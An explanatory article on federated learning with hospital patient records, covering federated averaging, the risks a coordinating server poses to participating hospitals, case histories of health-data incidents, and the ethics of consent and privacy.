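# Federated learning on patient records when hospitals do not trust the central server

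## How hospitals train one model without pooling their records

Federated learning is a way of training a single machine-learning model on data that several organisations, in medicine mostly hospitals, hold separately. An organisation runs a coordinating server that sends each hospital a copy of the shared model. Each hospital trains its copy on its own patients' records, which stay in the hospital, and sends the result, called an update, to the server. The server then combines the updates into a new version of the model.

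McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) proposed and named federated learning at Google, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had mobile phones in mind, but health care soon became one of its main uses. Promoters say it is good for privacy because hospitals share no patient-level data. How much a hospital still has to trust the server depends on what the server receives and decides.

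### Too few patients in one place

Most hospitals see too few cases of most diseases to train a good model alone. Ellrott, Malladi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* that the United States had more than 2 million new cancer cases in 2025, but only about a tenth of those patients were in California, the state with the most. For a rare disease, every hospital may have too few patients.

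Most hospitals have few examples even of in-hospital deaths. Tertulino, Alencar and Almeida (2026), in *Protocol Choices Matter More Than the Aggregation Algorithm*, used a database of intensive-care stays at 208 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015. Only 49 of the hospitals met their minimum of 100 recorded deaths, and a hospital at that minimum has about 65 deaths for training after some patients are set aside for testing.

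A hospital that trains a model on only its own records is doing local training. The obvious alternative is pooled training, in which hospitals copy their records to one place and train one model on all of them. Pooled training is the usual benchmark for accuracy. It also lets an analyst compare records across hospitals and lets the computer shuffle all the patients' records together during training.

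Privacy laws and hospitals' own policies restrict or prohibit collecting patient records centrally, especially across borders. Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues (2026), in *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research*, cite the US health privacy law HIPAA and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Ellrott and colleagues add that pooling concentrates computing and storage costs, requires many slow agreements, and creates a single point of failure for security. Some institutions also withhold data for competitive reasons.

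Pooling is still possible. The 208-hospital database pools records stripped of identifying details, and much federated learning research splits such databases back up by hospital and simulates the network on one machine. Zhang and colleagues cite a review in which only about 5% of healthcare studies involved a real deployment. That may change in Europe. The European Health Data Space, an EU initiative for exchanging health data across borders, is testing a federated model, according to *The limits of privacy enhancement in healthcare federated learning*.

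### One round of federated averaging

The standard method is federated averaging, and four terms are enough to follow it.

- A model weight is one of the numbers inside a model that set how strongly one quantity, such as a blood test result, pushes the prediction up or down.
- A gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight, giving how fast the model's error rises or falls as that weight changes.
- A batch is the group of records from which the computer calculates one gradient before it adjusts the weights.
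- A local epoch is one full pass through a hospital's own training records.

Training proceeds in rounds, and each round goes like this:

1. The server picks the hospitals that will take part and sends them the current weights.
2. Each hospital splits its records into batches. For each batch it calculates the gradient and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. It does this for a fixed number of local epochs.
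3. Each hospital sends its changed weights to the server.
4. The server averages them, counting each hospital in proportion to its number of patients. The average becomes the starting point of the next round.

Tertulino and colleagues ran 50 rounds, each with three local epochs and a batch size of 512. At those settings, a hospital with 3,000 training records has six batches per epoch, so in each round it takes 18 small steps and then sends one update.

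The averaging in step 4 follows this formula:

new weight = Σₖ (nₖ / n) × wₖ

Here wₖ is the value that hospital k returns, nₖ is the number of patients it trained on, n is the total across all participating hospitals, and Σₖ means "add up over the hospitals".

Take a single weight that the server sent out as 0.50. Hospital A, with 1,000 patients, returns 0.40. Hospital B, with 3,000, returns 0.60, and hospital C, with 6,000, returns 0.55. Their shares of the 10,000 patients are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, so the new weight is

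0.1 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.04 + 0.18 + 0.33 = 0.55.

A plain average would have given about 0.52. The weighted average equals hospital C's own value only because A's lower value and B's higher value happen to cancel out. The server repeats this calculation for every weight in the model, and even the small digit-reading network in the original experiments had 199,210 weights. The hospitals could instead send the changes (−0.10, +0.10 and +0.05), but this would reveal the same information, because the server already has the starting value of 0.50.

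Each hospital's result is weighted by its number of patients because the average error over all patients is the weighted average of the hospitals' errors. If each hospital calculated one gradient over all its records and took a single step, the weighted average of the results would therefore be exactly the step that pooled training takes. Federated averaging gives up this equality to reduce communication. It lets each hospital take many steps before reporting back, and after the first step each hospital is working from slightly different weights.

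Averaging separately trained neural networks may not produce a good model. McMahan and colleagues tested this with two models that recognize handwritten digits, each trained on a separate set of 600 images. The average was bad when the two models started from different random weights, but when they started from the same weights, it had a clearly lower error on the full training set than either model alone. Every hospital therefore has to begin each round from the same copy of the model.

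### How studies measure accuracy

Most of the medical studies report accuracy as AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a model that predicts death, AUC is the probability that it gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. When Zhang and colleagues predicted iron deficiency from routine blood counts at 25 donation centres, local training averaged 0.845, while pooled training and a variant of federated learning both reached 0.872.

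AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. One model in the experiments by Tertulino and colleagues had a respectable AUC of 0.820, but at the conventional cut-off of 50% risk it predicted death for 84% of patients, when about 2% died. It did so because synthetic deaths had been added to each site's training data. A doctor who read its output as a probability would greatly overestimate most patients' risk of death.

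### When hospitals' data disagree

Hospitals differ in their patients, their equipment and how they code diagnoses. The field calls these differences heterogeneity. Among the 49 intensive-care hospitals, the number of stays ranged from 808 to 5,499, and the share of patients who died ranged from 5.3% to 17.5%. Each hospital's training drifts towards the weights that suit its own patients, so the hospitals' updates pull the shared model in different directions. With more local steps, each hospital's training can drift further.

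McMahan and colleagues tested an extreme case with 100 simulated participants, most of whom had examples of only two digits. Averaging still worked, but it took 229 rounds to reach 99% accuracy, compared with 20 rounds at the same settings when the digits were evenly mixed.

Medical data can also be uneven enough to disrupt training. Tertulino and colleagues built a second federation from 12 care units of one Boston hospital, where the emergency department had 79% of the stays and mortality ranged from 0.3% to 20.3% across units. Plain averaging produced its best model after about seven rounds on average, and the model then got steadily worse. Keeping the model from round 50 instead of the best one lowered the AUC by 0.084. Across the 49 separate hospitals, by contrast, the model improved almost to the end.

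Researchers have proposed many corrections. FedProx adds a penalty that grows as a hospital's weights move away from the shared ones. SCAFFOLD estimates each hospital's drift and subtracts it at every step. SCAFFOLD came first in both federations, but on the 49 hospitals the best of seven combining rules beat the worst by only 0.009 in AUC. Federated averaging remains the baseline in biomedical work, according to *Safeguarding biomedical AI*, even though it degrades when hospitals' data differ.

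Better averaging will probably not solve the problem of rare complications. Ellrott and colleagues note that if each hospital has seen a complication only once or twice, there is no way to gather those cases into one larger set, as pooled training would.

### Hospitals are not phones

Much of the research on federated learning is designed for phones, and its assumptions often fail for hospitals. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) calls the phone setting "cross-device" and the setting with a few institutions "cross-silo". A cross-device network may have up to ten billion participants. The server samples perhaps 50 to 5,000 of them for each round, cannot address any particular phone, and will probably use each phone only once per training task. A cross-silo network typically has 2 to 100 participants. The server can address each one by name,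 and each is almost always online and can take part in every round.

The practical worries also differ. For *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21 people who work on cross-silo projects, many of them in health care. Few named communication as a major challenge, although much of the research tries to reduce it. They talked more about privacy law, trust between the parties and persuading organisations to join.

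Hospital networks also differ in how their data are divided. In horizontal federated learning, hospitals hold the same kind of data on different patients. *Federated learning in cancer imaging* (Shi, Li and Cai, 2026) gives the example of several hospitals that each have MRI scans of their own patients. In vertical federated learning, the parties hold different data on the same patients, as when a hospital has the scans and a biobank has the genomes.

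Federated averaging as described above works only in the horizontal case, because every hospital must be able to train the whole model on its own. In the vertical case, no party has all the inputs, so the parties exchange intermediate results of the calculation instead of complete sets of weights. Horizontal learning accounts for 11 of the 19 studies in the review *Federated Learning in Public Health*.

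### What the coordinating server sees, chooses and controls

McMahan and colleagues acknowledged at the outset that "some trust of the server coordinating the training is still required". In some designs, hospitals send updates directly to one another without a server, but somebody still has to choose the model and its settings. In the ordinary design, the server never receives the patient records. The hospitals may settle many of the choices below by contract, but the server carries them out. Without further protection, the server does the following.

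- The server distributes the model's design and the program that trains it, including the batch size and the number of local epochs. On the platform that Zhang and colleagues built, the code for each study arrives as a bundle at run time, so nobody has to update code at the hospital.
- It sets the initial weights. The documentation of Flower, a widely used software framework for federated learning, recommends this in *Implement strategies*. The alternative is for the server to ask one randomly chosen participant for its weights.
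- It chooses who takes part in each round. It also decides what each participant gets, and Flower allows it to send different models or settings to different hospitals.
- It receives every hospital's update separately, in every round. The averaging formula needs the patient count that goes with an update but has no use for the hospital's name. In a network of known institutions, the server normally has both. Hospitals may also report how well the model did on their own patients, and they need common summary figures, such as the typical value of each blood test, to put their data on the same scale.
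- It produces the combined model. That means applying the averaging rule, which in some systems includes a vote on which updates to use, as a European Union (2025) briefing, *TechDispatch on Federated Learning*, describes. The server then holds the new weights, sends them out for the next round, and stops the training after a fixed number of rounds or once the model performs well enough.

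## Why a hospital may distrust the coordinating server

Trust here means relying on a party that could harm you without your finding out. Even a hospital that thinks highly of the organisation behind the server is trusting it in this sense, because nobody at the hospital can see what happens to an update after it arrives. A safeguard reduces the trust a hospital needs if it prevents the server from doing harm or makes the harm visible. A signed promise does neither, though it may make harm less likely.

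### Four ways a server can fail

The mildest threat is an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol while its operator studies the data it receives. The hospital would not notice, because every round runs normally. The operator can compare a hospital's update with the model the server sent out and try to reconstruct patients' records, which researchers call gradient inversion. The operator can also test whether the hospital trained on a particular person's record, which they call membership inference. If hospitals report patient counts and accuracy in every round, the operator may see a hospital's caseload shrink or its results worsen over a few months without attacking anything.

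A malicious server departs from the protocol. It might send one hospital a model altered so that the hospital's update reveals more about its patient records. It might include only that hospital in a training round, which defeats any protection that depends on combining several hospitals' updates. It can also give every hospital a corrupted final model.

The server's most direct attack is to copy the patient records themselves. On platforms where the server supplies the training program, such as the one Zhang and colleagues built, that program runs inside the hospital and reads the patients' data. A firewall that lets only updates out may not prevent the theft, since the program could write records into the update. At four bytes per weight, an update for even the small digit-reading network with 199,210 weights could hold about 800 kilobytes.

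The defence is to read the code that runs at each site, which requires staff who understand it. Chomutare, Babic and colleagues (2024), in *Implementing a Nordic-Baltic Federated Health Data Network*, describe a network of hospitals, universities and companies in five countries. They concluded that for every training job, each site needs someone who thoroughly understands the code that runs there, but reported that sites could not always find the right expertise.

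Even if the operator is honest, intruders can break into the server and steal whatever it has stored. Averaging requires each update only until the round ends, so if the server deletes updates promptly, intruders get the current model and perhaps the latest round's updates. They can steal far more from a server that keeps every update for debugging. In the federation that Tertulino and colleagues simulated, with 49 hospitals and 50 rounds, such a server would hold 2,450 updates if every hospital joined every round. Intruders who stay and take control of the server can do whatever a malicious operator could.

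Finally, the operator may use the updates for other purposes, because a court or government orders it to or because it can make money from them. An archive of updates could help train a commercial product, and the patient counts and accuracy reports could help an insurer compare hospitals. A company that buys the operator would also get the archive. All of this may be lawful, and the people involved may see nothing wrong with it. A contract that only forbids attacks on patients' privacy would not prevent such uses.

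### Who might run the server

Which failure a hospital should worry about most depends on the operator.

| Operator | Main worry | What holds it back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rival hospital | It competes for the same patients and can learn about another hospital's numbers and case mix. It may have treated some of the same people, which makes them easier to recognise. | Its own duty of confidentiality, and its need to keep working with the others |
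| Technology company | It has the skill to extract information from updates and products that could use it. | Contracts, regulators and its reputation |
| Cloud provider | Its administrators control the machine, and a court can order it to hand over what the machine stores. | Customers in every industry who would leave |
| State agency | It may hold registers that help to identify people, and a later government can change its purpose by law. | Courts, parliaments and data protection authorities |

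These are tendencies, and the roles overlap. A university might run the server software on a machine rented from a cloud provider, in which case the hospital relies on both. In ordinary federated averaging, the machine has to read the updates to average them, so encrypting the connection and the disk does not fully protect the updates from the provider. A large provider probably has better security than most hospitals, but one break-in there can affect many more hospitals.

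Hospitals can also share control of the project. The members of the Nordic-Baltic network jointly decide why and how they process data, which makes them "joint controllers" under EU law, and they have agreed to a code of conduct. This gives each member a say in what the server is used for, but someone still has to maintain the single central server that combines the updates.

### Other hospitals and whoever gets the model

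A hospital that fully trusts the server may still distrust the other members. Every member receives the combined model, and in a small network that can be enough to work out another member's update.

Suppose that only hospitals A and B take part, with 1,000 and 3,000 patients. For one weight, A returns 0.40 and B returns 0.60, so the new value is 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.55. If A knows both patient counts, it can take away its own share and solve for B's value:

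(0.55 − 0.10) / 0.75 = 0.60.

A can repeat this for every weight to recover B's whole update, which the server also has. If a third hospital joins the round, A can recover only the average of the other two hospitals' updates. Members can also corrupt the shared model by sending false data or altered updates, which is known as poisoning.

A network may share the finished model much more widely than any update, for example with a device manufacturer or with hospitals that took no part in the training. These recipients never see an update, so hiding updates from the server does not stop them from running the model on as many real or invented patients as they like and studying its outputs.

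### What happened when outside companies held records

Experience gives hospitals reason to be wary of outside companies. In the best-documented British case, the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, gave Google's AI company DeepMind the details of about 1.6 million patients to test an alert system for acute kidney injury. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), found that the trust had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act. According to the ICO's *Royal Free* (2017), the trust had not told patients enough, and they would not reasonably have expected this use of their records. The ICO asked the trust to establish a proper legal basis, assess the effect on privacy and commission an audit.

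The regulator ruled against the hospital. SecurityWeek reported that the regulator could have fined the trust up to £500,000 but did not, and that it required nothing of DeepMind because the law made the trust responsible for the data. DeepMind pointed out in *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we’ve learned* that it had acted on the trust's instructions throughout and that nobody had raised a problem with security. It also admitted that the original contract could have been much more detailed, and wrote "We got that wrong" about its failure to treat the work as accountable to patients and the public.

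So a hospital can break the law even when the company it works with follows the hospital's instructions. The rules were also hard to know in advance. A year after the ruling, the Information Commissioner said in a letter, *Common law duty of confidentiality* (Denham, 2018), that she knew of no guidance that specifically addressed how health organisations could adopt such technology without breaching patients' confidence.

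The American case involved more patients but led to no comparable ruling. Ascension, a large non-profit health system, agreed to send its 50 million patients' clinical data to Google's cloud, according to Harvard Business Review's *Why Google’s Move into Patient Information Is a Big Deal* (2019). The project, code-named Nightingale, drew wide criticism after The Wall Street Journal reported on it. In *Our partnership with Ascension*, Shaukat (2019) replied for Google that the arrangement was standard practice. The contract barred Google from using the data for anything except its services to Ascension, and from combining them with Google's consumer data.

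Google and Ascension signed their agreement on patient data in August 2018, according to Google's written answers to US senators (2019). Google employees whom Ascension had individually approved could see identifiable records in order to configure and tune a search tool for doctors. Patients typically could not opt out, because US health privacy law lets a hospital share records with a service company under a suitable contract. The senators asked how many employees had access and how many people's records Google had received. Google gave neither number and referred the second question to Ascension.

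Google also listed safeguards, including encryption, logs of every access and a rule that no engineer could change the code alone. Outside auditors checked its systems periodically. But a patient could not verify any of this and had to rely on the two organisations.

In February 2024, ransomware attackers stole data from Change Healthcare, a UnitedHealth company that passes insurance claims between health care providers and insurers. HHS's *Change Healthcare Cybersecurity Incident Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the company first reported 500 people affected, the minimum for a public listing, because it was still counting. HIPAA Journal reports that the official breach portal now shows 192.7 million, which UnitedHealth called the final total in a statement carried in PYMNTS's *US Health Dept Says UnitedHealth Hack Impacted 192.7 Million Consumers’ Data*. Change told Healthcare Finance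 News that it knew of no misuse of the data and had seen no medical record databases in the stolen files.

A break-in at a company that handles patient data for hospitals and insurers tends to reach more patients than one at a hospital. In 2024, these companies, called "business associates", filed 16% of the reports of large breaches in the United States but accounted for 85% of the people affected, according to the HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Annual Report to Congress on Breaches of Unsecured Protected Health Information*. Without the largest breach, which affected about 192 million people, their share of the people affected falls to about 29%, which is still well above their share of the reports.

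None of these cases involved federated learning, and it could not have replaced the services involved, because an alert about a patient's kidneys, a doctor's search of a chart and an insurance claim all need that patient's own record, whereas a coordinating server receives model weights. The three cases are good evidence that outside parties get hacked and that hospitals hand over data on terms their patients know little about, but they don't show how much harm those parties could do with model weights.

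### Liability, money and reputation

A hospital may also distrust the server for reasons that have little to do with patients' privacy, such as liability. In the United States, a contractor that loses patient data has to tell the hospital. The hospital can delegate the task of telling patients, as HHS confirmed for Change's customers, but it is ultimately responsible for making sure they are told.

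Contractors can also have to pay for a data breach. Conduent, a business services firm, agreed to pay $80 million, or about $1.30 per person, to settle a class action over a 2024 incident that affected the health data of 62 million people (Coker, 2026, *Conduent Agrees to Pay $80m to Settle Data Breach Class Action*). A hospital that joins a federated project would want to know who pays if the server leaks data and whether the operator could afford it, since a university research group probably could not pay $80 million.

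A hospital with a large or unusual set of records also has a financial interest to protect, because companies want such data. In a federated project, its competitors get the same model as it does, however few records they contribute. If the server's operator can also sell the model, the hospital has given away part of the value of its data even though no records left the hospital. It also risks its reputation, since patients who read about a leak will blame the hospital they know.

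It is hard to say how much each motive matters to hospital staff, because most interview studies question other groups. *The potential of federated learning for public health purposes* draws on 14 interviews in Europe in 2021, half with experts in federated learning and half with experts in EU data protection law. Most of the 14 worked at universities or for governments. *Anonymization, accountability, and access* (2026) also relies on a small number of experts, and its recruitment may have favoured people active in EU-funded projects.

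*Federated learning's uncomfortable truth* (Peltonen and Chomutare, 2026) is a first-hand account of three years of the Nordic-Baltic network, which by then had nine institutions. The main obstacles included coordination work and members' different interpretations of privacy and risk. The account leaves out hospitals that refused to join, so it may understate how much distrust there is.

Studies of other kinds of health data sharing suggest that institutions sometimes hold back for reasons other than distrust. In *Challenges and Opportunities for Data Sharing Related to Artificial Intelligence Tools*, stakeholders in Thailand mentioned a lack of staff time and few incentives to share data outside their own organisation. Better protection against the server would not free up staff time. *Perspectives of Patients, Health Care Professionals, and Developers* covers 21 people's views on a blockchain-based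 system for exchanging health records. Most liked the idea of patients controlling their own data but doubted that institutions would cooperate.

### The argument that joining requires no trust

Supporters of federated learning have an answer to worries about the server. Written out in full, it goes like this:

1. Patients' records never leave the hospital.
2. An update reveals nothing about any individual patient.
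3. The finished model reveals nothing about any individual patient either.
4. The server does only what the hospitals ask of it.

Therefore a hospital can join without trusting the server.

Few researchers would accept all of this without qualification. *Securing Federated Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (Abid, Benkaddour and colleagues, 2026) opens by describing a method that lets hospitals build models together "without revealing patient data", then immediately describes attacks against it. But the unqualified version is common, and there are good arguments for it.

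Federated learning keeps patient records at each hospital instead of in a central store. The European Union briefing notes that this makes a single breach very unlikely to expose all the training data. It also gives each hospital better control over who can reuse its records. *Technical and legal aspects of federated learning in bioinformatics* (2025) suggests that this may make both patients and institutions more willing to take part in clinical studies.

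The claim about updates is also plausible. An update can reduce thousands of records to one value per weight, and none of those values belongs to any one patient. The European Union briefing describes reconstruction as complicated and possible for only a fraction of the training data, though it also warns against assuming that updates are anonymous. The finished model combines updates from all the hospitals over many rounds, so one patient's influence on it should be smaller still. The server's operator also has reasons to behave well, since it is usually a known institution with a contract to honor and a reputation to protect.

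If updates and models reveal nothing about individuals, a curious operator, a thief or a new owner can learn nothing about patients from them. The claim about the server's conduct is meant to rule out altered models and rogue training programs, which can reveal far more than an ordinary update. The hospital has to be able to check that claim itself, because taking the operator's word for it would mean trusting the server.

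## Why patient privacy matters ethically, and what it is weighed against

There are at least four reasons to protect patient records, and one of them, the patient's control over later uses, applies even when nothing leaks. The argument that a hospital can join without trusting the server is about what other people could learn about its patients. Proof that updates and models reveal nothing would therefore address the risk of exposure but not the patient's control.

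### Four reasons to protect patient records

Clinicians have a duty of confidentiality. Patients who need treatment tell doctors things they might tell nobody else, on the understanding that the doctor will keep them private. A doctor who passes them on breaks a promise, even if the patient never finds out and loses nothing. It is hard to decide what the promise covers, since doctors routinely share information with specialists, laboratories and public health authorities. If doctors may share whatever patients reasonably expect them to, a standard that Britain's regulator applied to the Royal Free, a hospital could weaken its own duty by posting notices that change what patients expect. A notice probably shouldn't weaken the duty, though, because a sick person can't easily go elsewhere after reading it.

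A hospital can take away patients' control over their records without disclosing anything. In *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI*, Hatherley, Søgaard and colleagues (2025) imagine a patient called James with a history of body dysmorphia, a disorder in which people fixate on supposed flaws in their appearance. He discovers that the hospital is using his record to help train a model that scores the attractiveness of nose-surgery patients. When he tries to withdraw, an administrator tells him that the hospital doesn't need his consent, because federated learning shares no data with third parties. James gave the information for his own treatment, and thinks he should therefore have a say in how else it is used.

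One record barely affects the model, which weakens James's claim. If he withdrew, the developers would build almost the same model, and it would upset him just as much. That leaves his objection to being complicit, and it isn't obvious how much other people should give up to respect it.

Exposure can also do concrete harm. An employer who learns of a psychiatric diagnosis may dismiss the employee, and an insurer may refuse to pay. In one of the two focus groups in *Perspectives on Health Data Sharing Among Patients*, people particularly feared disadvantage or dismissal at work. Some of the heart patients interviewed for *Patients' experiences and perspectives regarding the use of digital technology* expected insurers to deny payments because of something in their records. Outlawing such discrimination would not fully protect patients, because the laws are hard to enforce when rejected job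 applicants rarely find out why they were rejected, and no law can stop neighbours from thinking less of someone.

Finally, patients who distrust the health service may withhold information or avoid care. Connected by Data's *Connected Conversation* (2024) records a discussion about reusing data from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) and about a data platform run by the US company Palantir. Participants warned that worries about who can see a record might stop people seeking help.

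Trust, however, depends on what patients believe, which may have little to do with how well a hospital protects their privacy. Wang and Dubey (2024, *The Role of Privacy Guarantees in Voluntary Donation of Private Health Data*) asked 494 people in the United States whether they would donate their medical record to help develop a treatment. When the recipient was a non-profit organisation, 89% were willing even if the description mentioned no privacy protection. Telling people about audits made little difference, except in one scenario with a for-profit recipient. A hospital that hid its projects well could keep its patients' trust, so trust is a reason for real protection only if patients tend to eventually find out about them.

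### A stolen update that nobody decodes

Suppose a thief copies a hospital's update on its way to the server. A skilled attacker could reconstruct some patients' records from it, but this thief never tries and later deletes the file. Did anyone wrong the patients?

Nobody lost a job or paid a higher premium, so there was only a risk of concrete harm. If that risk itself counts as a harm, then every hospital harms its patients whenever it stores a record on a networked computer.

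Confidentiality gives a better answer. Stealing an update is like stealing a sealed letter from a doctor to a specialist, which wrongs the patient whether or not the thief opens it. The hospital also does wrong if it sends the update without protection, because it is being careless with something patients entrusted to it, even if nobody steals it. If the hospital takes reasonable precautions, it breaks no promise.

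The theft of the update matters less to the patients' control over their records. If they never agreed to the training, the hospital had already overridden their wishes before the update was stolen. Their trust suffers only if they hear about the theft, which would give the hospital a reason to keep it quiet. This is a good reason not to justify privacy by trust alone.

When a hospital sends an update, it can't know whether a thief will decode it or how much decoding methods will improve over the next five years. It has to judge the risk by what someone could learn from the update.

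### A smoker who took no part

The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork gives the example of a medical study showing that smoking causes cancer. An insurer that already knows a woman smokes reads the study and raises her premium, although she took no part in the study. She is worse off because of the research, but nobody disclosed anything about her.

Suppose her premium rises from $100 to $130 a month. The harm from taking part is the difference between what she pays if the study includes her record and what she pays if it doesn't. The study shows that smoking causes cancer either way, so she pays $130 in both cases, and taking part did her no harm. The harm from what the insurer learned about smokers from the study is the difference between what she pays now and what she would pay if the study had never been done, which is $30 a month.

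Suppose she did take part, and the insurer uses the finished model to find out that she has early lung disease. It then raises her premium to $200 a month. She would have paid $130 if her record had not been in the study, so taking part cost her $70 a month.

Dwork helped invent differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what an observer sees. It is meant to prevent losses like the $70, which depend on the person's own data. The $30 loss follows from the fact that smoking causes cancer, so no way of protecting records can prevent it without also hiding that fact.

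No doctor broke the smoker's confidence and nobody used her record, so concrete harm is the only one of the four reasons that explains why she might complain. But if her $30 counted against the study, it would also count against most of epidemiology. The same finding also gives her a reason to quit smoking. A rule about what insurers may charge for would help her far more than better protection of the study's data.

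Hospitals still have some responsibility for what people learn about groups from a model. *The limits of privacy enhancement in healthcare federated learning* points to clinical AI systems that consistently gave patients of colour lower priority than white patients, and argues that such harm can arise even when all the data stay anonymous. A patient can't avoid this harm by opting out of training, because the model will score her anyway. Before joining, a hospital should therefore ask what the model is for and whom it might harm, since no privacy test will reveal this.

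The two kinds of harm are also harder to separate in small groups. If a network has only three patients with a rare disease, a finding about the group is almost a finding about each of them, and leaving one patient out could change the result.

### The case for using the records

Leaving patient data unused also leads to deaths. If a hospital keeps its records out of every project, some patients will get a later diagnosis or worse treatment because nobody built a better model. Nobody can identify these patients, and they will never know they were affected, so people blame hospitals for leaks but almost never for declining to join research. This probably makes hospitals more cautious than they should be.

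Models trained on data from few hospitals also work badly for other patients. According to *Privacy-preserving federated prediction of health outcomes using multi-center survey data*, a model trained at one site may rely on peculiarities of that site unrelated to the disease, and may discriminate more against under-represented minorities. The gain from adding hospitals can be modest, though, as in the study of iron deficiency in blood donors.

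Training on records from more hospitals will not fix every bias, either. Hatherley and colleagues note that Black patients tend to get weaker pain relief than white patients who report similar pain. If most hospitals treat patients this way, a model trained on all their records will learn the same bias. Doctors must also use the model for it to help patients.

Some ethicists go further and argue that patients owe a contribution to medical knowledge. On their view, everyone who sees a doctor benefits from what medicine learned from earlier patients, so a person who refuses to contribute in turn is free-riding. The argument is strongest if contributing burdens patients little, which is more plausible with federated learning because the records stay in the hospital.

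There are several replies:

- The cost isn't equally small for everyone. A person with a psychiatric diagnosis risks more than a person with a broken wrist.
- A debt to medicine isn't a debt to whichever company sells the model. Hatherley and colleagues cite a worry that hospitals may pay double, by contributing data and then buying access to the result.
- A duty to give doesn't entitle anyone to take. Most people think the well-off should give to charity, but a charity still can't help itself to their bank accounts.

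The argument may show that patients should agree, but not that hospitals can go ahead without asking them. Hatherley and colleagues allow that a duty to contribute might weaken the requirement for consent when research is low-risk, protects privacy and serves the public. This seems reasonable for a publicly run project to detect sepsis, for example, if patients are told about it and can opt out, but it wouldn't cover the model that upset James.

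### Does keeping records local replace consent?

In answering James, the administrator treats consent as a matter of where the data go. Some federated projects encourage this view. *Linking health data with trust* (2026), from the EU-funded heart disease project CVDLINK, says that the model updates "carry no personal information". Even if that were always true, it would address only concerns about disclosure, while James objected to a use of the data.

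A hospital that trains a model on records it collected for treatment is using them for a new purpose, even though they stay on the same disk. *Dissolution of Continuity of Ethical Governance in Data Science Health Research* calls this repurposing data in place and warns that the hospital's authority to do it may be weak. Bak, Warnat-Herresthal and colleagues (2026), in *Does Swarm Learning Solve Federation Opacity?*, agree that federated learning still needs a justification such as patient consent, and say the same of swarm learning, which has no central server. *Federated Learning in Public Health* lists as an open question whether existing consent agreements cover federated training.

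Hospitals in serious projects treat privacy as an ethical question even when patient records stay on site. In *An international multi-centre study to develop and validate federated learning-based prognostic models*, 16 centres trained models for anal cancer and exchanged only figures such as model coefficients. Each centre still had to get approval from an ethics committee or its equivalent, and the study lists each centre's consent status.

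Keeping records local lowers the risk but doesn't replace consent. Lower risk is still one of the conditions under which a committee might reasonably let a project go ahead without asking everyone. Asking everyone takes time and money, and it can bias the model, because the people who agree may differ systematically from those who don't. Hatherley and colleagues report that many patients accept less control once they understand these trade-offs, provided that the research benefits the public.

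Federated learning makes it hard for a patient to withdraw completely. A hospital can drop the patient's record from the next round, but the server has already averaged earlier updates based on that record into the shared model. A hospital that offers patients the right to withdraw should tell them whether it will only stop using their records or also remove the records' influence from the model.

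### What patients and the public think

Very few studies have asked people about federated use of their records. The closest evidence comes from focus groups commissioned by TRE-FX, a British project to run analyses across several secure research databases without moving the data. The participants, drawn from a nationally representative panel, knew little about the idea beforehand and liked it better after reading an explanation. They still worried about security, misuse and losing control of their data, and they wanted outside regulation and a choice to opt in or out. They also praised the value of a "centralised data pool", which federation avoids, so some may not have understood the idea.

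TRE-FX recommended letting people choose individual projects, but then suggested that at scale it would be ideal to reassure the public instead, which the participants had not asked for.

Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026), in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, surveyed 51 Belgian patients as part of a federated learning project. About 45% were willing to use AI tools for their own diagnosis, and about 45% were unsure. The project had also planned to study whether patients would share their data to develop AI, but the paper doesn't report on that.

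The remaining evidence is about health data sharing in general, and its most consistent finding is that people care who gets the data. *Health data sharing in Germany* surveyed 1,004 people by telephone and found that 43% would share data with public research institutions and 29% with private ones, while 66% were unwilling to share with technology companies. In Britain, 40% would share with pharmaceutical and medical research companies, according to a 2024 NHS survey cited in HDR UK's *Exploring public attitudes to health data research across the UK* (2025). In Belgium, *Public Perceptions of Personal Data Spaces for Citizen-Centered Health Data Governance* (van Schyndel, van Noord and colleagues, 2026) found that willingness to share depended much more on the type of recipient than on the purpose.

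Attitudes to insurers vary by country. German respondents were most willing to share with health insurers, at 57%, but NHS Cheshire and Merseyside's *Public and patient perspectives on non-traditional health data uses* reports that access by insurers was "a clear red line" for residents. One possible reason is that most Germans belong to public insurance funds that don't charge sick people more.

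One Chinese study bears on who should run the server. In *Public preferences for health data sharing governance* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), 1,481 people chose between data-sharing schemes. They preferred a neutral third party linked to the government as custodian of general health data, but a public hospital for sensitive data. The study was about custody of the data themselves, and people might worry less about a server that receives only model updates.

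People also want to be asked for consent. In a 2020 survey of 3,539 US adults, consent mattered more than data deletion, regulatory oversight or transparency, according to Hagen in *Survey*. Of 951 respondents to a question in *Patients' and Publics' Preferences for Data-Intensive Health Research Governance*, 40% thought it fairly important that patients and the public be involved in decisions about consent and information, and another 31% thought it extremely important. The 44 participants in HDR UK's *New public dialogue finds people want more proactive transparency* (2022) supported research on sensitive data but felt that researchers told the public too little about it.

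It is unclear how much these opinions would change with better information. DARE UK's *A pilot public dialogue* (2026) describes three workshops in Birmingham where 22 people discussed AI trained on sensitive data. They were hopeful about the benefits but worried about commercial involvement, and they wanted clearer consent. However, the discussion kept drifting to ChatGPT.

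## What a hospital's model update can reveal about its patients

A model update can reveal information about individual patients, so a hospital cannot assume that it is safe to send one to a server it does not trust. An update based on one patient can contain the whole record, and a server can sometimes separate the records in a batch of a hundred or more. Researchers still disagree about how often this could happen in a real project, which depends on the model, how the hospital trains it and whether the server follows the protocol.

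### Recovering one record by division

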